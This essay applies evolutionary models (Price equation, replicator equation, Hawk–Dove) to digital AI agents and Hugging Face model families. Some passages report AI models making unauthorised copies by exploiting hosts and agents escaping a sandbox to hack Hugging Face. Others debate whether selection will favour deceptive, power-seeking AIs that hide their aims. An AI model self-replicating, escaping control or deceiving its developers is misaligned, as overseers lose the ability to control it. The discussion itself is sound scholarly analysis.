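# Modelling selection among digital agents that grow, reproduce at any age and switch strategies

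## What classical evolutionary models assume, and where digital agents differ

Evolutionary models describe how a population's make-up changes when some members multiply faster or last longer than others. Biologists developed the main ones in the twentieth century for plants, animals and microbes. Each model leaves out many details of life. Some omit age, some omit body size, and most assume that an individual's behaviour is fixed from birth to death. These omissions matter very little for a field of annual flowers.

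Classical assumptions may cause larger errors when applied to digital agents. A digital agent is a program, running or in storage, that can hold resources such as computing time or money and that a machine can copy. It doesn't have to mature before it reproduces. An operator can save it to disk and restart it unchanged a year later. It may gain ten times the hardware without being copied, and it may change its behaviour while it runs. Selection can still act on such a population, but a model suited to annual flowers may measure the wrong quantity and so mispredict which agents will prevail.

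### Lewontin's three conditions

In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals differ in form, physiology and behaviour (variation); different forms survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction); and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). A population that meets all three will change.

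Lewontin's wording of the heredity condition turned out to be stricter than necessary, because a trait has to pass from parent to offspring but the reproductive advantage it gives does not. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) gives the example of a population in which height is heritable and tall individuals leave more offspring than short ones. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproductive success.

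The conditions are otherwise very permissive. Lewontin did not specify a mechanism for heredity, and he thought cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. He did not require scarcity either. Two bacterial strains with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Godfrey-Smith adds that variation need not be random, so the conditions also cover a program whose parent rewrote it on purpose. The AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* finds all three conditions in AI development. Systems differ because market demands differ, later systems keep some traits of earlier ones through learning or direct copying, and people more often copy the systems that seem more useful.

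Software can, however, copy itself so exactly that it fails the condition of variation. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that a language model which copies its own weight file (the numbers that determine its behaviour) makes a perfect copy, and on his account it therefore replicates but cannot evolve. Yet if two different models both copy themselves exactly and one does it faster, the faster one's share of the population still rises, just as with the two strains in broth. Because no new types arise, change ends once selection has sorted the existing ones.

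Hintze also built language models that do vary. Each emits a "genome", a 1,791-byte program that trains a new model to emit the same text. He followed one lineage for three generations and drew 20 offspring genomes from each generation's model. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every error in the rest broke the program. He then added 1,027 bytes of comments, which the computer never executes. One offspring had a harmless copying error in the comments, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited it. The models had only about 1.2 million parameters, but variation and heredity arose in them without an outside program to introduce mutations.

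### Basic terms

A type is a class of agents that share the inherited features under study. For example, bakers propagate sourdough starters by giving away pieces of them, and rye starters are one type and wheat starters another. A lineage is an agent and all its descendants.

A strategy is a rule of behaviour, such as a commuter's rule to take the motorway unless the radio reports a jam. An agent may inherit its strategy, learn it, or change it later, so two agents of the same type can follow different strategies.

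Fitness measures how fast a type or lineage multiplies. If every cook who knows a soup recipe teaches it to two friends a year, and every cook who knows a cake recipe teaches it to one, the soup recipe has higher fitness, even if the cake tastes better. One can measure fitness as offspring per lifetime or as growth per unit of time, and the two measures sometimes give different results.

A generation is a set of individuals who arrive together and whose offspring form the next set. A school year-group is similar, since its members enter and leave on the same dates. A town's population doesn't divide into generations this way, because babies arrive every week and an aunt can be younger than her niece.

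A life history is the timetable on which an organism grows, reproduces and dies. An apple tree, for example, grows for several years before it first fruits, then fruits every autumn for decades. Hazard is the probability of permanent loss per unit of time. If a café breaks one in a hundred of its glasses each week, regardless of their age, the glasses have a constant hazard of one per cent a week. A car tyre's hazard rises as its tread wears down.

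### What each model takes for granted

The Wright–Fisher model is one of the oldest in population genetics. As Czuppon and Traulsen (2021), in *Understanding evolutionary and ecological dynamics using a continuum limit*, set it out, the population always has *N* members. At each step every member of the new generation picks a parent at random from the old one and takes on its type, and the old generation vanishes. Selection enters as a bias in the draw. If *k* members belong to type A, and A has an advantage *s*, the chance that a newcomer has an A parent is

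(1 + *s*)*k* / ((1 + *s*)*k* + *N* − *k*).

With 100 members, ten of them A, and an advantage of ten per cent, this comes to 11/101, so A should rise from ten to about eleven, though chance may still take it to seven or fifteen. The Moran process is a similar model without separate generations. One individual at a time reproduces, and its offspring replaces another. The population size is still constant, so every birth requires a death. This is a reasonable assumption for a full habitat but a poor one for a data centre with idle machines, where a new agent need not replace an existing one.

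The replicator equation, the standard tool of evolutionary game theory, tracks each type's share of the population in continuous time. A type's share grows at the type's own growth rate minus the population average. Theorists first developed the equation for symmetric games with finitely many strategies, where all players choose from the same finite list (Cressman and Tao, 2014, *The replicator equation and other game dynamics*). Its basic form does not include an individual's age or size, or any strategy outside that list.

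A Leslie matrix accounts for age. It is a square table whose top row holds the average number of offspring at each age, and whose entries just below the diagonal hold the chance of surviving from each age to the next. Multiplying the table by the current number of individuals at each age gives the numbers one time step later. The birth and survival rates stay the same at every step.

Godfrey-Smith uses such schedules in an example that shows why they matter. Every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Anyone who counts offspring per individual will find no difference between the types. Now let *l*(*x*) be the chance of reaching age *x*, and *m*(*x*) the number of offspring at that age. The daily growth factor λ of each type solves

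1 = Σ λ^(−*x*) *l*(*x*) *m*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all ages. For A this reduces to 2/λ = 1, which gives λ = 2. For B it reduces to 2/λ² = 1, and λ is the square root of 2, about 1.41. Start with one newborn of each, and after ten days there are 1,024 As and 32 Bs. The calculation assumes asexual reproduction and schedules that never change, and the growth factors describe a population whose mix of ages has settled down.

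Life-history optimisation is used to find which of the feasible schedules, of the same kind as above, gives the highest fitness. It usually assumes an organism that grows but cannot reproduce while juvenile, and whose body deteriorates with age. Life-history models mostly ignore crowding and competitors' behaviour, and game models mostly ignore age, but a model of digital agents needs to include all three.

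The table sets the main assumptions beside the digital case. Its last three rows concern assumptions that the basic forms of several models share.

| Model | Assumption | Digital case | Real today, or hypothetical? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright–Fisher | The whole population reproduces at once and then disappears; numbers stay constant; the types belong to one fixed species | An agent makes copies at any moment and goes on running; numbers rise while hardware lasts | Real, though people supply the hardware |
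| Replicator equation | An individual has no age or size | An agent gains resources without copying itself and has no adult size at which growth stops | Larger allotments of hardware are real; open-ended growth on an agent's own account is hypothetical |
| Replicator equation | Shares change because types multiply at different rates | An agent changes strategy while it runs | Real |
| Leslie matrix | Birth and death rates depend on age alone, and everyone ages one step per step | Storage stops the clock and a restart resumes it | Real |
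| Life-history optimisation | A juvenile period comes first; the body wears out | A copy has its parent's abilities at once, and a file does not wear with use | Real for exact copies; a successor that needs training does have a juvenile period |
| Several | Lineages split and never rejoin | Two agents merge into one | Real when engineers combine models; hypothetical as an agent's own decision |
| Several | Each individual lives or dies separately | One bug, outage or shutdown order removes every copy | Real |
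| Several | Offspring differ from parents by small, random changes | A parent designs its successor | Real in research systems under human supervision |

### Biology broke many of these rules first

Most organisms don't meet the assumption in the first row either. Godfrey-Smith notes that most lack separate, synchronised generations, and lists basil and many insects among the species that have them. Modellers have long accepted this mismatch because simple and age-structured models often agree, especially when selection is weak. For example, *Distribution of the Fittest Individuals and the Rate of Muller's Ratchet* models how harmful mutations accumulate in a population, and the version with overlapping generations gave the same results as the Wright–Fisher version. Overlap alone is therefore no reason to discard the older models. Problems arise when the types differ in their timing, as A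 and B do above.

The assumption of constant population size also has a standard fix. Bacterial populations fluctuate and only some cells divide, so *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* uses the Wright–Fisher model with *N* as an effective population size, which may be far smaller than the actual number of cells. This works for estimating the role of chance, but would be less helpful for working out how many agents are in storage and when they will return. A better precedent for that question is the seed bank, the stock of dormant seeds in the soil that can germinate years after their parents died.

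Some living things also have the traits in other rows. Strawberries spread by runners and aspens by root shoots, without sex and with no clear boundary between one plant and the next. In the laboratory, the death rate of the freshwater polyp *Hydra* hardly rises with age. Bacteria pick up genes from cells that are not their parents. An article that Stuff republished in 2026 compares this with a language model that finds useful code and builds it in, but the comparison is loose because a bacterium does not first work out which gene it needs.

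Bet-hedging models have described shared failure for decades. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses one in which every member of a lineage faces the same environment and chooses between two actions, only one of which succeeds in any given generation. If all members make the same choice, the lineage dies out the first time that choice fails. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the fraction choosing each action equals the probability that the action succeeds. In the same way, running a thousand identical copies of an agent on one provider's machines gives little protection against a fault they all share.

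Economists already model agents that change strategy. *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sandholm, 2014) describes populations whose members occasionally get a chance to switch strategies, which they do according to a simple rule called a revision protocol. A differential equation then approximates the behaviour of the whole population well over finite spans of time. The theory assumes large numbers of small, anonymous agents, so it does not cover an agent that holds half the hardware. It also does not cover every way a strategy can change. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-replicating programs overwrite one another's code, so nothing guarantees the orderly reproduction found in the Moran process.

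It is unclear whether growth without copying counts as natural selection. Godfrey-Smith considers a population in which nobody reproduces and disease kills one type faster than the other. The shares of the two types change, but he is inclined to call this only a part of natural selection. The simulations in *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* instead support the view that selection can drive evolution among things that never reproduce. This disagreement matters little for prediction. An agent that persists and accumulates hardware changes the distribution of resources, and a model that tracks only births will leave out this change.

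Agents that design their own successors have the weakest precedent in biology. Plant and animal breeders direct evolution, but they are not the parents of the organisms they breed. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, contrasts DNA mutations, which are small, random and roughly reversible, with design by AI systems, which may produce descendants quite unlike their parents in a single step. His model replaces the random walk of mutation with a one-way tree of possible programs. In this model, fitness is not guaranteed to rise over time without further assumptions.

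### What present systems do

Copying is the best-established item in the table. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which language models made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the host machines. Sustaining a population undetected is much harder than making a copy. Hintze expects the covert spread of a current large model to be easy to detect, because storing and running it takes so much computing power. He also finds that reproduction by teaching offspring is not yet technically or economically feasible for large models.

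The evidence that agents choose when to reproduce comes from simulation. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), language-model agents gathered energy in an artificial world and could spend it on offspring. They reproduced without being told to, and some waited for larger reserves than others. The paper infers "intrinsic reproductive drives", but the experiment can't support that conclusion. Reproduction was a move in a game, the analysis covered only one small model (GPT-4o-mini, because of the cost), and the human writing used to train such a model includes many descriptions of creatures that store food and have young.

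Research systems already generate and select their own successors. Lo and Zhao describe the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful changes for later generations. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) covers a wider family of methods that maintain many variants at once and apply selection, mutation and crossover to them. Lo and Zhao also report OpenAI's account of roughly 10,000 concurrent agents that worked for about 88 hours on a mathematical problem in 2026, but those agents shared intermediate findings in a common search rather than competing to leave descendants.

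In nearly all of this, people control what matters most for selection. Harris observes that humans still decide which programs get computing resources and therefore which lineages grow. Boudry calls this domesticated evolution in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, but he disagrees with Müller and colleagues about how near undomesticated evolution may be. An agent that earns its own hardware, decides when to copy itself, and designs a successor without human approval remains hypothetical.

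## What counts as an individual, a parent and a lineage

All the models above start from a count of individuals. It is usually clear what one daisy or beetle is, but anyone counting digital agents has to choose what counts as one, and the choice can change the result. If a company runs 900 copies of one language model and 100 of another, then switches off 800 of the 900, the first model's share of running copies drops from 90 per cent to 50, but its share of model files stays the same because the company still has one file for each model.

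### Four possible units

The simplest unit is a model's file of weights. A running instance is one execution of those weights, together with the text it is working on. An agent may also have its own files, such as instructions, code for its tools and notes from earlier jobs, and it can keep these when its owner replaces the weights. Several agents can form an organisation, with separate roles and rules for passing work between them.

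| Unit | What a copy contains | What can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers in the file | Any of the numbers, after more training |
| Running instance | The weights and the text in working memory at that moment | The text, the task and the hardware, most of which disappear when the instance stops |
| Defining files and memory | Instructions, tool code and notes, with or without the weights | All of these, and the choice of model that runs them |
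| Organisation | Every member's files and the division of labour | Membership, roles and rules for sharing work |

Boudry reports that developers already use cycles of variation and selection to improve full models, users' prompts, and system prompts (a model's standing instructions). In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the heritable part is an agent's code, which a language model rewrites. If that language model stays the same throughout, a researcher who counts only weights as heritable will conclude that nothing has evolved.

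Many running instances leave nothing behind, although they seem the natural equivalent of organisms. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* quotes Eric Drexler, who holds that selection in machine learning acts on parameters (the weights), architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems that face pressure to survive. Drexler adds that one system may start dozens of models for brief tasks and have no lasting, unified core.

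That doesn't rule out organisations as units. A restaurant chain hires and loses cooks all year, yet it opens each new branch with the same menu and training manual. A system of short-lived models could be a unit in the same way if people copy the whole arrangement, the arrangements differ, and the differences affect how often people copy each one.

The right unit can also change over time. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes evolutionary changes that alter the units of evolution. The distant ancestors of animals were single cells that reproduced separately, but a skin cell today leaves no descendants outside the body it belongs to. If operators stopped copying individual agents and began copying only whole teams, a modeller would have to switch the unit from agent to team at that point.

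### One thousand instances of one model

Suppose one of 1,000 running instances of the same weights finds a better way to work and writes it in a note. The operator notices the improvement and copies whatever contains the note. How far the improvement spreads depends on what a copy inherits.

Suppose first that the operator deletes all notes at the end of each job and starts every new instance from the original weights. The improvement is lost when the instance that found it stops. Because no instance can pass anything on to a later one, the 1,000 instances are parts of a single individual, much as leaves are parts of a tree. Starting another 1,000 instances makes this individual bigger but gives it no offspring.

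If each of the 1,000 instances keeps its own notes, and every copy starts with its parent's notes, there are 1,000 individuals. Copying the one with the improvement once raises the share that have it from one in 1,000 to two in 1,001, or from 0.1 to about 0.2 per cent. The instances that have it can then found a lineage.

The number of individuals can also lie in between. If the instances work in 20 teams of 50, each team shares one notebook, and the operator copies only whole teams, there are 20 individuals. The improvement reaches all 50 members of its team as soon as they read the notebook, and copying that team once raises the improvement's share from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. If all 1,000 instances share a single notebook, the whole set is one individual, and the improvement reaches every instance through learning, without any copying.

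What counts as an individual also depends on the trait. A tendency to flatter users that comes from the weights is the same in all 1,000 instances, so selection among them can't reduce it, even if their notes differ and selection acts on those differences. A modeller can therefore treat the instances as 1,000 individuals when studying working habits, but as one when studying flattery or a fault that would stop them all at once.

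### Why fixed species fail

Standard models also assume that each individual belongs to one type and inherits from parents of its own species. Fine-tuning, or training an existing AI model further on new data, nearly fits this assumption because the child has one parent and most of its parameters are nearly the same as the parent's.

Other methods fit less well. A developer can merge two or more models by combining their weights, which gives the result several parents. In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one's output. The new model may behave much like the original without containing any of the original's weights, and it can be a different size. An agent can also take a single tool or prompt from an unrelated agent. Its weights may then come from a large company, its instructions from a hobbyist and its notes from the previous agent in its job.

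In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe how traits are passed on using terms from the study of cultural evolution. Transmission is vertical when traits pass from parents to offspring, horizontal when they pass between members of the same generation, and oblique when they come from older individuals who aren't parents. They argue that as AI developers share innovations across lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

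Bacteria exchange genes, but selection still spreads antibiotic resistance among them. It can be more useful to follow the resistance gene than any one lineage of bacteria. Likewise, if thousands of unrelated agents adopt the same piece of code, a modeller may do better to treat the code as the unit of selection.

Descent among agents forms a network in which each link runs from an ancestor to a descendant, and a descendant can have any number of incoming links. The network has no loops as long as each new version counts as a new individual, because no individual can be its own ancestor.

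### Model families on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) conducted the largest study of such a network, *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. They collected the records of 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. They reconstructed families using the parent models listed in many of these records.

One family, descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members. Five of Granite's 18 children are fine-tuned versions and the other 13 are quantised, which means their weights are stored less precisely to save memory. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children. The family spans five generations, though some lineages on the site reach nearly 40.

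Laufer and colleagues treated each model's metadata, a short record that includes its licence, languages and task, as its DNA. They scored two models as similar if their records shared many terms, and gave rare terms more weight. For this comparison they used only fine-tuning links, which gave 191,072 parent–child pairs and about 120 million sibling pairs, so they estimated average similarity from samples.

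Members of a family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, but siblings also resembled each other more than they resembled their parent. Random mutation would make siblings less alike than parent and child. Suppose a parent has 100 tags and each of its two children changes ten at random. Each child still shares 90 tags with the parent, but the children share only about 81 with each other, because they mostly change different ones. If both children change the same ten tags in the same way, they share all 100 with each other and 90 with the parent. Laufer and colleagues conclude that changes on Hugging Face are fast and have a direction.

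Individual traits support this. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent–child links that recorded one, and the task changed in 23 per cent. The team found an order for the 20 most common licences in which 84 per cent of changes ran forwards. Licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in breach of the parent's terms. Descendants of models that supported many languages listed only a few, very often just English. Documentation shrank to about half the parent's length, and about 30 per cent of derived models had text labelled as automatically generated.

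The metadata is a weak substitute for DNA, however, because it consists of labels that people and software attach to a model. A model may have the same labels as its siblings but behave quite differently. Siblings may also share tags mainly because their developers used the same fine-tuning software. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the website affect what developers report.

The families are incomplete too, since the study could use only the parentage that developers declared. It counted two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 model as founders of separate families, and it left out companies' closed models. Merged models were much rarer than fine-tuned ones, and the similarity analysis excluded them because they turn a family tree into a network. Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all the models on the site may end up in one family if merging becomes more popular.

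### The Price equation

The drift towards English could arise because English-only models have more children, or because children support fewer languages than their parents. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates the two effects. It requires only a record of who descends from whom and a number for each individual's trait.

Let there be *N* parents. Parent *i* has trait value *zᵢ* and *wᵢ* children, and its children's average trait is *zᵢ* + *dᵢ*, so *dᵢ* is the change between parent and child. Write z̄ and w̄ for the parents' average trait and average number of children. There are *N*w̄ children in all, and their average trait is

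z̄′ = (1 / *N*w̄) Σ *wᵢ*(*zᵢ* + *dᵢ*).

The covariance of *w* and *z* is the average of *wᵢzᵢ* minus w̄z̄. It is positive when parents with a high trait value have more children. Subtracting z̄ from both sides and substituting the covariance gives

z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*)/w̄ + E(*wd*)/w̄,

where E means the average over parents. Frank and Godsoe (2020), in *The generalized Price equation*, describe the covariance term as the change due to altered frequencies and the other as the change due to altered measurements. The usual names are selection and transmission.

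Here is an invented case with three parent models, where the trait is the number of languages a model supports.

| Parent | Languages (*z*) | Children (*w*) | Languages per child | Change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 3 | 6 | −6 |
| B | 6 | 2 | 3 | −3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

On average, the parents support seven languages and have two children. The average of *wz* is (36 + 12 + 3)/3 = 17, so the covariance is 17 − 14 = 3, and the selection term is 3/2 = +1.5. The average of *wd* is (−18 − 6 + 0)/3 = −8, so the transmission term is −8/2 = −4. The mean should therefore fall by 2.5, from 7 to 4.5. The six children's language counts sum to 27, which also gives a mean of 4.5.

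Selection in this case favours models that support many languages, but the average number of languages falls because developers reduce the number each model supports as they adapt it. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that selection favoured models with few languages. Laufer and colleagues measured their drifts by comparing parents with their children, so the drifts belong in the transmission term. They also report that base models with large families tend to support many languages, as A does here.

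The example counts only the children in the new population, although digital parents usually keep running. A modeller can include the parents by counting each surviving one as one of its own descendants, with its trait unchanged. The values of *w* become 4, 3 and 2, the selection term falls to +1, and the transmission term is about −2.67. The average across all nine models is then 5.33, so old models that stay in use slow the change in the population.

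The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers put into it. It can't forecast the next step, because the next step's numbers are among its inputs. Forecasting requires a further assumption about why some agents have more offspring, which the equation doesn't supply. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes that the equation's combined simplicity and generality has led to misapprehensions about its meaning and proper use.

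### Several parents, or none

In the version above, every child has exactly one parent. A merged model has more than one, and a model trained from scratch has none. In *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009) derived an equation that allows any pattern of links between ancestors and descendants, including migrants with no ancestor in the population. The Price equation is a special case of it.

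An equation of this kind follows from averaging over links instead of individuals. Let ancestor *i* have *cᵢ* descendants, and let descendant *j* have *pⱼ* parents. An average over links counts each ancestor once per descendant, so the ancestors' average becomes z̄ + Cov(*c*, *z*)/c̄. It counts each descendant once per parent, so the descendants' average becomes z̄′ + Cov(*p*, *z*′)/p̄. The difference between these two averages is the average change along a link, *D*. Rearranging gives

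z̄′ − z̄ = Cov(*c*, *z*)/c̄ + *D* − Cov(*p*, *z*′)/p̄.

When every descendant has one parent, *p* doesn't vary, the last term is zero, and the Price equation remains.

This example uses the same three ancestors, A, B and C, with 12, 6 and 3 languages. This time a developer merges A and B into a model with 12 languages, C has one child with three, and a company trains a new model from scratch with nine. The average rises from 7 to 8. Each ancestor has one link, so the selection term is zero. The changes along the three links are 0, +6 and 0, so *D* is +2. The descendants have two parents, one parent and none, and the covariance of those numbers with their languages is (24 + 3 + 0)/3 − 8 = 1. The total is 0 + 2 − 1 = +1, which matches the rise in the average. Without the last term, the calculation would count the merged model twice and omit the new one.

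The modeller still has to decide what counts as a link. If a merged model is 90 per cent A and 10 per cent B, counting 0.9 of a link to A and 0.1 to B may be better than treating the parents as equal. Distillation is harder to classify because the student copies the teacher's behaviour but not its weights. A link from teacher to student makes sense when studying how a style of answering spreads, but not when studying a flaw that exists only in the teacher's weights.

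### Selection without reproduction

Some agents may never have descendants. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard and the biologist W. Ford Doolittle have argued that natural selection doesn't require reproduction. Bouchard ties fitness to persistence, which suits an aspen grove that lives for thousands of years by replacing its own stems. Doolittle argues that selection could have shaped the whole biosphere through survival alone, even though there is only one biosphere. He reasons that things that last have more time to acquire other traits that help them last.

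Differences in survival alone can change each type's share of the population. Suppose a population starts with 512 agents of each of two types, and none are copied. If one type loses half its members each year and the other loses a quarter, 64 of the first and 216 of the second remain after three years. The longer-lasting type's share has risen from 50 to 77 per cent.

The main objection is that survival alone only removes things, whereas complex adaptations need many improvements to accumulate. Reproduction helps by copying each improvement into many agents. Suppose any agent with a first improvement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a second. If it has 1,000 descendants, the chance that at least one of them finds it is about 63 per cent, but if it merely survives, the chance remains 1 in 1,000. Boudry and Friederich accordingly place growth without clear acts of reproduction, as in empires,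 among the marginal cases of natural selection.

This objection is weaker for agents that can improve themselves, because an agent that revises its own notes and code can accumulate improvements without reproducing. But those improvements come from learning, and selection only determines which learners are still running.

The Price equation can represent both. An agent that survives has a *w* of 1, and one that doesn't has a *w* of 0. The selection term measures the effect of losses, and the transmission term measures what the survivors have learned. For growth, one can count machines instead of agents, so an agent that expands from 10 machines to 30 has a *w* of 3.

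### The dispute over selfish AI

Researchers also disagree about how selection will affect the character of AI systems. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects AIs to outcompete people. He points out that AIs tend to improve quickly once they match humans at a task, as they did at the board game Go, whereas humans evolve slowly.

According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks also argues that AI development already meets Lewontin's conditions. He expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents and hand them more and more decisions because they want to beat their rivals, and he expects those agents to be deceptive and power-seeking. Animals do evolve altruism, but mostly towards relatives or partners who can return a favour, and he thinks AIs far more capable than humans are unlikely to have either relationship with them.

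*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls any trait "selfish" if it expands AIs' influence at humans' expense. One of its examples is an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. An obedient research assistant could be selfish in this sense, so evidence of such selfishness is not evidence that an AI wants power.

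Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal conditions for natural selection, but his conclusion relies on what blind selection does to wild animals. They use Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces, which places populations along several dimensions instead of sorting them into Darwinian and non-Darwinian. These dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes tend to have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case because developers borrow across lineages, make large leaps, and use some foresight to choose which variants to make and which to keep.

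Boudry and Friederich think the best comparison is domestication, in which humans control reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions too, but breeders have made many of them meek, since aggressive dogs were unlikely to have puppies. They accept that domesticated AI could still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI weapons for lethality. They also think competition doesn't necessarily erode safety, since airlines compete fiercely and flying has become much safer. But they admit that AI has more uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand.

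A capable AI might work out what the developers breeding it want and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so selection can't have made it selfish, unless deception built up gradually over many generations without developers noticing. This reply supports their claim about natural selection but offers little reassurance about deception, and they say explicitly that they don't rule out other catastrophes.

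Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In their "breeder" scenarios, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment without such control. Tierra is an example of an ecosystem. It is an artificial world in which programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, inside a sandbox they never left. It produced parasites, and then parasites of those parasites, though nobody had selected for either.

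Müller and colleagues worry more than Boudry does that breeding will fail. In passages Boudry quotes, they argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect their control over a cow, while AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may affect theirs. Boudry answers that chess programs far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. The comparison is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, while a coding agent can run commands on other machines.

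In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that developers can judge complex systems only by their behaviour, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry points out that animal breeders also worked without knowing genetics. But breeders never released a billion identical animals. A failure that happens once in a million uses would probably not appear in 10,000 tests, but would happen about 1,000 times in a billion uses.

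Müller and colleagues and Boudry also disagree about openly published models, which anyone can copy and change. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry, because so many users and competitors do the selecting. Boudry compares it to the many farmers and dog owners who created today's breeds without a central plan. The Hugging Face data partly supports both sides. Developers there often drop the licence terms of the model they adapt, so the company that released it doesn't control what its descendants inherit. But people made the choices in the study, including whether a model reproduced.

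Both sides agree that AIs that copied themselves without supervision would be dangerous. Müller and colleagues warn that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry accepts this and thinks some AIs will probably escape eventually, but he expects a long arms race like the one with computer viruses rather than the end of the world.

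Readers who commented on Boudry's later essay raised the July 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. The incident shows that agents can escape control without having gone through generations of selection. But to count as an ecosystem in Müller and colleagues' sense, the agents would also have to leave copies that inherited differences and spread at different rates because of those differences.

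Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They want assessments to cover both the model and the agentic system around it, which could get different results. For example, a company may fully control which weights it trains and releases, while its customers freely copy and edit the memory files of agents running on those weights.

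## The replicator equation: from growth rates to population shares

Unlike the Price equation, the replicator equation can forecast population shares, because the modeller assumes a growth rate for each type. In this section, fitness means a type's growth rate, which is the number of agents it gains per existing agent per day, minus losses.

### From numbers to shares

Let type *i* have *nᵢ* agents and growth rate *rᵢ*, so that d*nᵢ*/d*t* = *rᵢnᵢ*. Its share is *xᵢ* = *nᵢ*/*N*, where *N* is the total number of agents. The total grows at the average rate r̄ = Σ *xᵢrᵢ*, which weights each type's rate by its share. By the quotient rule,

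d*xᵢ*/d*t* = *rᵢnᵢ*/*N* − *nᵢ*r̄*N*/*N*² = *xᵢ*(*rᵢ* − r̄).

The total population size cancels, so shares change in the same way whether there are a thousand agents or a million. A type gains share whenever its growth rate is above the population average, even if its numbers are falling.

Suppose one type grows at 0.10 per day and another at 0.08, and the faster one starts with 1 per cent of the population. The ratio of fast to slow agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows at the difference between the two rates, 0.02 per day. It reaches 1 to 1 when e^(0.02*t*) = 99, which gives *t* = ln 99 / 0.02, or about 230 days. Halfway through that period the faster type has only 9 per cent. It needs another 230 days to go from 50 to 99 per cent.

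If this population began with one fast agent and 99 slow ones, it would have about 19 billion agents by day 230, more than anyone would have the hardware to run. But the forecast for the shares can still hold if hardware is limited. Suppose operators delete agents at random, at a rate of 0.09 per day. The growth rates fall to 0.01 and −0.01, and by day 230 the population has shrunk from 100 to about 20. Ten of those are fast, so the two types still reach equal shares on the same day. The deletions don't affect the shares because they lower both growth rates by the same amount.

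A growth rate belongs to a whole type, so one trait can spread or disappear because of another trait that comes with it. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) showed this in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They ran populations of 20 language-model agents that answered arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. Copies of the most profitable agents, with reworded prompts, replaced bankrupt ones. In one market, agents paid for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote but paid nothing for mistakes. Over 25 rounds, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160, and accuracy fell from 37 per cent to 10. Accuracy fell even though the market did not reward wrong answers, because the prompts that led to short answers also led to bad arithmetic.

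### Adding a game

A type's growth rate often depends on which other types are present. The best-known example is the Hawk–Dove game, which John Maynard Smith and George Price published in 1973. They showed that selection among individuals could explain why fights to the death are rare. Biologists had previously explained this by saying that total war would be bad for the species, as Tarnita and Traulsen (2025) recount in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*.

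In an invented digital version, two agents compete for the same idle machine. A Hawk floods its rival with requests until one of the two agents crashes, and a Dove withdraws if the other agent attacks. The machine adds 4 percentage points to an agent's daily growth rate, and a crash subtracts 10. When two Hawks meet, each wins half the time, so the average change for each is (4 − 10)/2 = −3 percentage points. Two Doves share the machine.

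| Payoff to | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 |

If Hawks have share *h*, a Hawk's average payoff is 4 − 7*h* and a Dove's is 2 − 2*h*. The replicator equation becomes

d*h*/d*t* = *h*(1 − *h*)(2 − 5*h*),

in percentage points per day. When Hawks are 10 per cent of the population they earn 3.3 and Doves earn 1.8, so Hawks spread. At 70 per cent, Hawks earn −0.9 and Doves 0.6, so Hawks decline. At 40 per cent both types earn 1.2 and the shares stop changing. This mixture is stable, and a small departure from it halves in about 58 days.

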